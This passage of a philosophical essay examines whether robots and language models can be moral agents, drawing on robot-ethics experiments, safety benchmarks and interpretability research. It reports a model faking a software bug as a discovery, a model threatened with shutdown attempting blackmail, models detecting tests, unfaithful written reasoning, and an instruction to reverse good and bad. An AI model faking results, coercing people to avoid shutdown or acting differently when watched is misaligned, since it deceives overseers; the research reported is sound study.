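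John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism" is also a claim about evidence, but it concerns moral patients. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), he argues that if a robot behaves roughly like beings we agree have moral status, we should grant it the same status. He says that behaviour is sufficient evidence that a being can suffer, and that we have no better evidence for people and animals. He does not claim that the ability to suffer is itself a kind of behaviour.

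His principle does not transfer automatically to moral agents, partly because mistakes about agents have different consequences. If we wrongly take the care robot for a moral patient because it cries out when kicked, we refrain from kicking a machine, whereas if we wrongly take it for an agent, we may blame it for an overdose and leave alone the people who caused it. It would be reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before calling the robot an agent.

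Conduct is also probably not the only evidence we have about robots. Engineers can read a robot's memory, look up how it was trained, and change one part of it to see what happens. They cannot do most of this to a human being. These methods may not show whether the robot feels anything, but they can quickly rule out some explanations of its behaviour. A visitor might watch the care robot for months without suspecting that a nurse was steering it from another room, but an engineer who opened its back panel would find the radio link.

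## Experiments with machines built to act or judge ethically

Researchers who build a robot themselves know how it works. They can list every step between what the robot detected and what it did, and anyone can ask whether those steps amount to acting for a moral reason. Few robots have been built to act ethically. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles. One was Winfield's own, and the other was by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. Most other work was theoretical or ran only in simulation.

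### Keeping another robot out of a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, put small wheeled robots into a 220 cm by 180 cm arena. Robot A had to drive to a goal on the far side, and robot H stood in for a human being. The arena had a hole 60 cm square that existed only in software. A tracking system gave A the location of the hole and showed where both robots were heading. H did not have this information and would drive straight into the hole unless something diverted it.

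A chose its actions with a "consequence engine", a simulator containing a model of the arena and of both robots. Every half second it went through these steps:

1. It took the current position and heading of both robots from the tracking system.
2. It picked one of A's possible next actions, such as driving to a particular point, and simulated the next ten seconds for both robots.
3. It scored how dangerous the result would be for A and for H.
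4. It did the same for A's other possible actions.
5. A rule compared the scores. If H would be equally safe whatever A did, A took an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it took the action that was least dangerous for H.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second was enough for 300 simulated seconds, or 30 actions.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with four actions and a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

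| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

The robot also considers the human's scores, which differ between actions, so it goes ahead right and accepts a collision to prevent the human's fall. If it considered only its own safety, it would go left or stand still. In the arena, A did this by driving into H's path. H's own obstacle avoidance then turned H away from the hole, so A did not have to push H.

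When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When one H was in danger, A left its route, intercepted H and then continued to its goal. It succeeded in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not say how many there were. They then added a second stand-in for a human, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one in 19 (about 58%) and both in 3 (9%). In the other 14 it saved neither. In one of these, it kept trying to rescue both until it was too late to reach either.

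A had no way to choose between H and H2. When it saved one, it was because the robots had started at slightly different places or times and the engine happened to detect one danger first. Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule, but they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis and should not be settled by engineers. A lifeguard who sees two swimmers in trouble may also have no reason to prefer one, but she knows she has to pick one quickly, and nothing in A's program represented that.

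A did respond to one kind of reason. If H had been heading somewhere safe, A would have kept to its own route. After reading the paper, the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told Winfield that the robot could take account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions, but that this was much less than being able to choose the right action all things considered. Winfield therefore counts A as one of Moor's explicit ethical agents. He also calls it an "ethical zombie", because fixed rules compel its decisions and it cannot justify them afterwards. It is much simpler than Véliz's moral zombie, which behaves exactly as a person does. A would presumably rescue a runaway shopping trolley if its program listed the trolley as H, and it would do nothing for someone about to drink poison.

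Trials cover only some of the situations a robot might meet. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield tried to address this limit in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). They wrote a simplified version of the consequence engine and applied model checking, in which a computer works through every state a model can reach. This confirmed that the engine would act to keep people out of harm's way whenever it could. That is stronger evidence about conduct than 33 runs, although it concerns the simplified version and not a physical robot. They also point out that somebody has to set the ethical priorities first, because the system cannot work them out.

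### Reversing the robot's aim

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two NAO humanoids, each 60 cm tall. One played a human who had to walk to one of two positions on the floor, only one of which earned a reward. The other robot, the human's assistant, had information about which was correct. It could do nothing, go to either position or point to either one. About once a second, it inferred the human's destination from the direction of walking, predicted the result of each option and chose the best. If the human was heading for the wrong position, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one. If the human was already on course, it did not intervene.

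They then changed a single line in the part of the program that scores how desirable an outcome is. One version made the assistant take the winning position for itself, and another made it misdirect the human whenever she was about to win, although it gained nothing by doing so. Its ability to predict her actions did not change.

The helpful robot's abilities could also serve a bad aim, but that does not show that it never valued the human's success. People's abilities can also serve bad aims. For example, a nurse who knows how morphine slows breathing could use that knowledge to kill.

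The ease of the change does not settle the question either. In Mele's story, scientists gave Beth new values, but nobody thinks that she had never really valued her old way of life. The change did surprise Beth, however. Her old values had shaped her plans, her friendships and her opinions of other people, so the scientists would have had a great deal to alter. Nothing else in the robot depended on the changed line. The robot had no memory of having helped and no opinion of cheats, so nothing in it conflicted with the new aim. The helpful version had a preference that guided its choices in this game. This is a simple functional state, and much less than we mean when we say that someone values honesty.

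In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) advocated ethical robots, as long as legislation prevented their misuse. By 2018 they thought the risk of tampering so great that they seriously doubted whether safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars, should make ethical decisions at all. In both versions they call robots tools and say that responsibility must always lie with humans. Their experiment supports the warning about tampering, but it does not establish that every robot must be a tool, because a different robot might have values that were much harder to separate from the rest of it.

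### A principle learned from ethicists

The Andersons wanted to derive their robot's ethical principle from experts' judgements about particular cases. In *Robot Be Good* (*Scientific American*, 2010), they describe a NAO robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot has to decide whether to accept the refusal, remind the patient later or inform the doctor. Its duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's choices can conflict.

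The Andersons described each training case by how far the available actions would fulfil or violate each duty, and recorded which action ethicists thought right. A learning program then searched for a general principle that gave the same answers. An earlier program of theirs, which advised health workers, learned a principle that nobody had written down for it. The principle was roughly that a worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would either cause some harm or forfeit a large benefit. Brophy notes that the reasoning of such systems is easy to audit, because a person can trace each recommendation through the steps that produced it.

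The robot needs some facts from the doctor, such as how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. Suppose that a tablet is due at noon and that missing it does no harm for three hours (the times are invented). If the patient says at a quarter past twelve that he will take it later, the robot gives priority to his choice and goes away. By three o'clock, the possible harm is large enough for the robot to remind him. If he still refuses at six and the danger has become serious, it informs the doctor. With another drug, the robot might follow the same principle and call the doctor within minutes.

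This is more flexible than a rule table, but the Andersons chose the duties and how to measure them. If the patient refuses the tablet because it reminds him of his wife's last illness, the robot can take this into account only if somebody enters it as a change in one of the quantities it already uses. A student nurse also learns from experienced people's verdicts on cases, but she may later come to think that some of them were wrong. The robot could not do this because it had no other standard to judge them by.

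### Constitutions for robots

When asked in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into a robot, roboticists replied that the laws were in English and asked, "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall this answer in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and think it is out of date, because a language model can take its rules in English. They use "robot constitution" to mean a list of rules that the developer places in front of each request to the model.

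Their method, like the Andersons', starts from cases. They take an ordinary picture of a home or office, captured by a robot or a person. They use a model to suggest something hazardous to add, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator to add it. The model then generates a description of what a robot might be doing there, good and bad instructions for the robot, and a rule that would exclude the bad ones. In the chainsaw example, this process produced a rule against ever pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

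To improve a rule, a model looks for a situation where following it would be a mistake, amends the rule to cover that situation, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, since surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on a benchmark called ASIMOV, drawing on altered pictures, hospital injury reports, and dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. A model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is the share of its answers that agree with human judgements. They also ran each test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution if it had one. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

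| Constitution | Normal | Told to reverse good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution (128 rules) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues' main result, 84.3%, is therefore an average that includes the reversed condition. In normal use, the best generated constitution, which was about 300,000 characters long, raised the model's score by about four percentage points compared with using no constitution. Asimov's laws, which are 370 characters long, raised it by one and a half points.

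In the reversed condition, the model without a constitution scored well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it must have reversed many of its verdicts. An English sentence telling it to reverse good and bad had much the same effect as Vanderelst and Winfield's line of code. With a constitution, the model seems to resist this instruction well, but the test made that easier because the instruction also told it to keep obeying its constitution. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the model without a constitution was also at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question.

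The reversal does not show that the model had no values of its own, since an actress can play a murderer convincingly without approving of murder. But she would stop if she noticed that the stage knife was real, and a test in which the model only answers questions cannot show whether it would stop playing a role if it noticed that the harm was real.

Sermanet and colleagues also used a model with a constitution in live video calls. It correctly objected to using a knife on somebody's hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana, because its constitution protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers count the banana objection as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. A person or machine still has to understand the purpose of rules written in English to apply them well.

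### Recognising danger and acting safely

In September 2025, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues released a successor, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* One case comes from a hospital report about a three-year-old who had one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model must predict the most likely injury, how severe it would be, and whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would reduce the risk.

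GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models in the test, correctly named the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written cases. They were less accurate at judging how an action would affect the risk, with a best score of 74%. When the danger appeared in a short video instead of a written description, GPT-5's accuracy in recognising it fell by 40 percentage points and Claude's by 27.

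In another part of the benchmark, the model receives a description of its robot body's limits, for example that it cannot lift anything over 20 kg, and has to point to the objects in a picture that it can safely handle. Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Many errors concerned which objects a particular gripper could hold. These scores are a year old, and the weakness may be easy to reduce. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 extra examples, and it broke the limits less often than any of the major models.

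Not all of these errors are moral ones. If a nurse misjudges a patient's weight and drops him, we would not usually say that she had failed to care about him. But errors in recognising danger do bear on moral agency, because Semler's first condition for responding to a moral reason is noticing the fact that provides it. A robot that can explain in writing why a child should not play near a hot stove, but fails to see that the child in front of it is about to touch one, cannot act for that reason.

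Language models now direct humanoid robots as well. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model, announced by Google DeepMind in July 2026, that can control a humanoid's whole body. In one example, the humanoid walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. A second model plans the robot's tasks and can stop it if somebody comes too close. Parada also introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. Parada gives no scores for it. The careful robot nurse also called for help, so a good score would be relevant to the morphine case.

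Timing matters too, since a robot that stops pouring a second late may scald somebody. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planning model found the right moment in 91.3% of timing tests, with an average error of just under a second. These are the company's own figures, and they measure perception more than ethics.

Even so, in most of the tests described here, a model gives a judgement but cannot act. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, criticises text-based safety tests for their limited coverage of physical consequences. On a real ward, one action can create a new hazard. If the care robot spills water while fetching a tablet, the patient could slip. The survey adds that resetting a test between attempts does not show that a robot could recover from its mistakes. A hospital cannot reset the ward, and we expect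 a moral agent to clean up after a mistake or warn people about it.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) by limiting the conversation to morality. A machine passes this moral Turing test if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by chance.

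They saw that this gives great weight to talking well about morality. The judge could instead read descriptions of what a person and a machine actually did, with any clues to their identity removed. But then a machine might fail because it behaved better than people do. In the comparative version of the test, the judge only says which of the two acted less morally, without trying to identify the machine. The machine passes if judges do not choose it significantly more often than the person.

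A machine can still pass the comparative version despite serious faults. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of actions and judge the machine's action less moral in 48 and the human nurse's in 52. The machine passes, but the nurse's 52 lapses might all be brusque remarks, while the machine's 48 include a fatal dose of morphine. A hospital would want to know how bad the worst actions were, which the count does not measure.

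In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz reject judging a machine's morality by how well it imitates people, arguing that such a test can reward deception and poor reasoning. It may also accept worse conduct than the machine is capable of, since the machine only has to match people. They would rather have designers verify how a system reaches its decisions, so that its reasoning is transparent and reliably predicts what it will do. The model checking of Winfield's consequence engine is a small example of such verification. Block's table machine supports their objection, because it could pass any test of conversation without reasoning at all.

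A defender of the test could argue that a patient who needs morphine benefits more from good conduct than from a transparent design. That is fair if the machine keeps behaving well after the test. But a machine that imitates well has learned what satisfies its judges, which may not be good conduct. Verification is also limited, because nobody can yet check a large language model as completely as Dennis and her colleagues checked a few rules.

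The moral Turing test still has supporters. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, writes that a machine that passes it may truly count as a moral agent. But in the same passage she says that a moral agent must have a sense of self, be accountable for its actions and be capable of not doing the right thing. The test doesn't test for any of these, so passing it cannot be enough if all three are necessary.

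### Moral advice from language models

In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 adults in the United States to compare explanations of why certain acts were wrong. People had written some of the explanations, and GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had written the others. The participants did not know this at first, and they rated the model's explanations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. After the researchers told them that a computer had written some of the explanations, they identified which ones more often than expected by chance.

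GPT-4 therefore did well enough to pass the comparative test but failed the original one. Brophy cites the study in connection with passing a moral Turing test, but that applies only to the comparative version. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have been able to identify the model's answers partly because they seemed better than a person's. Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed the comparative version because of this problem.

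In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in *The New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In another part of the research, Americans preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans.

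These results are good evidence that people like the models' moral advice. They are weaker evidence that the advice is right, since readers may also respond to a patient tone, a clear structure or a tactful opening. Appiah writes for newspaper readers who expect some wit and a definite opinion, and the model did not have to meet those expectations. More importantly for moral agency, nobody in these studies had to act on the advice. A man may explain well why people should keep their promises and then break his own. We would look at more than his explanations to judge whether he is a moral agent, and it seems reasonable to do the same with a machine.

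### From moral performance to moral competence

Newer research tries to test how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are acceptable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) sets out a distinction that Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew earlier that year. Moral performance is producing morally acceptable answers, while moral competence is being able to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. This is close to Kant's distinction between acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty, except that a model could be competent in this sense without having a will.

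Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other difficulties that their proposals for testing competence must address. The first is that many considerations interact in a moral decision, and a model must also recognise which facts are irrelevant. The second is that a model can answer from several moral standpoints that may be incompatible. For example, it might tell one doctor that a patient's refusal of treatment is final and another that saving the patient's life comes first, giving a good argument each time.

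Giving different answers is not always a fault. A hospital chaplain may speak differently to a Catholic and a Buddhist without giving up her own convictions. It is hard to find out whether the model has anything like those convictions, or only a range of standpoints, one of which it adopts depending on the question.

"Competence", like "agent", has a weaker and a stronger meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mostly uses it for the ability to identify and weigh moral considerations and reach a suitable judgement. According to the survey, current language models lack competence in the stronger sense, which also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Véliz would require these of a moral agent, so a test of the weaker kind of competence might not help resolve her disagreement with Semler.

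Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, find three faults in earlier tests. The tests use ready-made cases that point out the morally relevant facts, they look at the verdict and neglect the reasoning, and they rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information. Kilov and colleagues instead assess whether a model can:

- identify the relevant features of a case;
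- judge how important each one is;
- say what moral reason it provides;
- combine the reasons into a coherent judgement;
- recognise what it does not yet know.

In one study, six models generally did better than people without expertise in ethics on the usual ready-made cases. But several did worse than people on new cases in which the relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant ones. A nurse on a busy ward nearly always has to pick out the relevant facts herself. For example, she may have to notice, without being told, that the most important fact that morning is that one patient has stopped complaining.

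*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The study made morally irrelevant changes to cases and asked eight models to list the features that mattered. The changes affected how many features the models listed, but the moral content of the lists stayed much the same. This is evidence against the suspicion that any distracting detail will mislead a model. But the lists could be stable without being accurate, since a model could overlook the same important fact every time, and the method does not depend on a comparison with human answers.

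The two studies may therefore both be right, since models may be fairly consistent in what they pick out and still miss things that people would see. The mistakes are as informative about moral agency as the successes, because they show which facts the model can treat as reasons. A care robot that always noticed pain but never humiliation might respond to one moral reason and miss another, as some people do.

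### What right answers leave open

A right answer has several possible explanations. The trolley problem and other famous dilemmas appear in many books and articles, so a model may have learned the expected answer along with the question. It may also be responding to the wording. *MoralBench* (2024) found that models with high scores on one part of its test sometimes did badly on the other, and suggests they had learned to recognise patterns and keywords. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

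New cases in plain language can reduce the first two problems. A hospital could describe the morphine case without the words "overdose" or "consent", change the drug, and mention the missing approval only in passing. If the robot still refused and called for help, its refusal would probably not depend on a remembered answer or a familiar phrase. But its explanation might still leave out what caused the refusal, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

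## What measurements inside AI models show about intention and self-knowledge

To look for an intention inside a machine, researchers need an account of intention that does not already assume a human mind. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave one in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats an intention as part of a plan and describes it by what it does. If a nurse decides to fetch the doctor, she then has to settle further questions, such as which stairs to take and who will watch the patient. She rules out anything that conflicts with her decision, such as starting a long job on another ward. She also doesn't reconsider it every time somebody calls out to her, though she would if the doctor walked in. A wish constrains her much less, since she can wish both to fetch the doctor and to sit down with a coffee, but she cannot sensibly intend to do both at once.

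Semler drew on theories that define beliefs and desires by what they do, and Bratman's account treats intentions in much the same way. Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) applies Bratman's account to machines on this basis. If intentions are states that organise action and guide deliberation, a program could have them whether or not it felt anything.

These are claims about causes, so experiments can test them. Researchers can change a state inside a model and see whether its later choices change as the account predicts. The experiments so far concern language models working with text and code, so they bear on a robot only if such a model directs it, which excludes Winfield's wheeled robots and a care robot with a rule table. Even in a robot that a language model directs, a separate program may move the limbs. An intention in the model would then count as the robot's only if it controlled what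 the limbs did.

### Reading and changing unspoken words

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through many layers that each change the numbers. The last list determines what the model is likely to write next. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to read the lists in between. They worked mainly on Claude models, made by Anthropic, which also published the research.

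Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model is disposed to say at some point, even if it never says them. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the first list would change the second. Averaging over a thousand texts separates what a pattern generally disposes the model to say from the pattern's effect in a single sentence. Multiplying the numbers at a layer by J_ℓ and then applying the model's final step for choosing words gives a ranking of words.

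In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but it ranked high in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the patterns for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else the same, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the swaps didn't work merely because the "spider" pattern contained some of the answer "8".

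Another test is closer to Bratman's account. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

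Even if "fight" was only a prediction of how the line would end, it functioned much like an intention, because the model was writing the line and the prediction guided its choice of the words leading up to "fight". The test did not measure persistence, since the plan lasted for only one line and nobody tried to distract the model from it. A robot that set out to fetch the doctor would have to keep to its plan through several interruptions, and drop it if the doctor arrived.

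### Honest conduct and what lies behind it

Mill's example of a tyrant who rescues his enemy in order to torture him shows why it matters what plan an act belongs to. The lens can sometimes help identify that plan. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a fault in some software, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the verb "add", before its own text contained any word related to deception.

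The lens can also show why a model behaved well. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a story in which it worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In 180 runs, it never attempted blackmail. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and in 71% of runs the model wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words, the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

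Like Kant's shopkeeper, who was honest while honesty was profitable, the model was perhaps a little more reliable while it recognised a test, a circumstance that might not last. However, suppressing so many patterns may have disturbed its judgement in other ways, and in most of the runs with those patterns suppressed it still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

A training experiment tested more directly whether moral concepts influence conduct. The researchers took ten thousand unfinished tasks and added a question where each broke off, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. They trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for its models. They did not train it to do the tasks differently, and they did not ask it to reflect in the later tests.

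One of those tests gave the model 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software fault, and asked for a progress report. A second language model scored each report from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting it as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more prominent in the lens, and when the researchers suppressed 176 such words, the average rose to 0.22. Suppressing them had no effect on the model without this training. In a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, suppressing such words reversed only part of the improvement.

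This is evidence that something connected with honesty helped to cause the honest reports. In Semler's terms, it bears on whether a model counts a moral fact as a reason and changes its decision accordingly. However, the lens lists words without showing how they are related. "Patient", "dose" and "harm" might appear whether a care robot meant to prevent an overdose or to cause one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the lens misses concepts with no single-word name, that some of its readings make no sense to them, and that a well-practised bad habit might never show up in it.

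They also looked for signs that the model monitors its own conduct. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the opening of its answer in favor of the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the lens. The word was much weaker when they made the model state a factual error, so it was probably more than a general signal that something was wrong. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. If the "BUT" was an objection, it had little effect on what the model did, whereas a conscience should at least sometimes make an agent stop.

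Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, so outside checks matter. It invited comments from independent researchers, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model whose inner workings anyone can examine.

### Whether models can report their own states

Chakraborty requires a moral agent to know its own beliefs without inferring them, and conversation alone cannot show whether a model does. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by inserting a known state into a model and asking the model about it.

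He recorded a model's internal numbers when someone asked it about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average numbers for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He then told the model that he might plant a "thought" in it, added the pattern to its internal numbers in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had detected a thought before naming the word, and then identified the word correctly. Otherwise, the pattern might have made the model say "bread", and the model could then have inferred from its own answer that a thought had been planted.

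Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the strength and layer that worked best. In 100 trials with nothing planted, Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect a thought. The planted patterns also did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. But success depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed.

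Uzay Macar and Li Yang found the same ability in other models, again at modest rates and with no false alarms. They did not find it in base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Base models have already been trained on human descriptions of thought, so imitating those descriptions is probably not the whole explanation.

In another experiment, on intention, Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if he planted the pattern for "bread" in its internal states before the answer, but not if he planted it afterward. So the model seems to judge whether it meant something partly by checking what it had been about to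 say.

The model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. People also invent reasons for choices they did not make. In experiments on "choice blindness", psychologists asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many people did not notice the swap and explained why they had chosen the face they were handed. If such mistakes ruled out self-knowledge, people would lack it too.

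Chakraborty could still object that these results fall far short of what he demands. A person who believes that whales are fish can normally say so when asked, while the best model missed a planted thought four times out of five. Detecting a planted word also differs from knowing one's own belief, because to believe something is to take it to be true. Lindsey did not test whether a model could detect a planted belief, and suggests that others try. The results do count against the claim that robots could *never* know their own states directly, at least if "directly" means without observing their own behaviour. If it means that the knowledge has to feel like something, no experiment of this kind could satisfy him.

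### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text could explain why a care robot refused to give morphine, without any measurements inside the model, but only if it is a reliable record. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested its reliability in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

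A model's later explanations of what it did can be just as misleading. In earlier research at Anthropic, a Claude model added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare such mismatches with the stories people invent about their own mental processes.

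But writing out its reasoning can also help a model reach its answer. When Gurnee's team suppressed the most active words in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, the model became much worse at solving mathematical problems without writing out the steps. It did far better when it could write them out, apparently because the text then held information that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. A long written calculation may therefore show fairly well how a model reached its result, but a short explanation of a moral choice may be a poor guide to how the model made it.

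In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also warned that new ways of training or designing models could make written reasoning harder to read or less informative. Tests inside the model would then matter more to a hospital. Engineers could, for example, suppress the model's representation of the danger to the patient's breathing and see whether the robot still refused the morphine. If it did, its stated reason was probably not why it refused.

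### Minds or patterns in human text

Some philosophers think language models already have much of what Chakraborty calls input. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions and understand what they say. The experiments with spiders and rhymes give their view some support, because the states involved play some of the roles that philosophers use to define beliefs and intentions.

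Others see models' apparent introspection as only a pattern learned from people. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) points out that the text models learn from contains many examples of people reflecting on their thoughts. This is a good reason to distrust what a model says about itself, but a weaker objection to experiments that alter a model's internal states, because these do not depend on trusting what the model says. Children also learn from other people how to talk about their thoughts, and we do not conclude from this that they have no thoughts.

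Lu's objection is more specific. He says that an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it can work out for itself which moral principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. None of these conditions requires consciousness, but he denies that current language models meet any of them. A model that refuses to help with a crime is following limits that its developers imposed. Lu compares this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by applying people's rules very quickly. AlphaGo, by contrast, found Go moves that professionals later studied and adopted. Lu thinks we could say that a machine had its own morality if it developed moral principles in a comparable way and people learned from them.

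Lu and a follower of Bratman would disagree about the honesty training. After the training, concepts connected with honesty affected what the model did, and for some purposes that may be enough to say that it intended to be honest. Lu would answer that Anthropic chose the principles and trained the model to repeat them. That resembles the designer argument and faces the same reply, that parents choose a child's first principles too. Lu's third condition gives him a better answer, because a child can later criticise what her parents taught her. Researchers could test whether a model can do the same by giving it two principles that conflict in a new case and seeing whether it revised one, kept to the revision the following week, and acted on it.

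In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) also consider it important to keep to a revision over time. They follow John Rawls in defining a person as a being with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and they argue that a machine could have both without feeling anything. But people exercise these capacities over a whole life, while a single run of a language model may last a few minutes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that today's systems can reason well and plan thoroughly, but do not think these systems are persons yet. They expect that developers would have to build the missing capacities deliberately.

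### Felt experience

None of these measurements detects felt experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it, and Lindsey says that his results do not bear directly on it. The measurements might show access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and report. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work by Gurnee's team, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

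In one experiment, the researchers suppressed the most active words in part of a model's middle layers. The model stopped using the language of experience to describe its own stream of consciousness and began to sound detached and mechanical. The same change occurred when it described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The suppressed words seem to help the model write about experience in general, not just its own.

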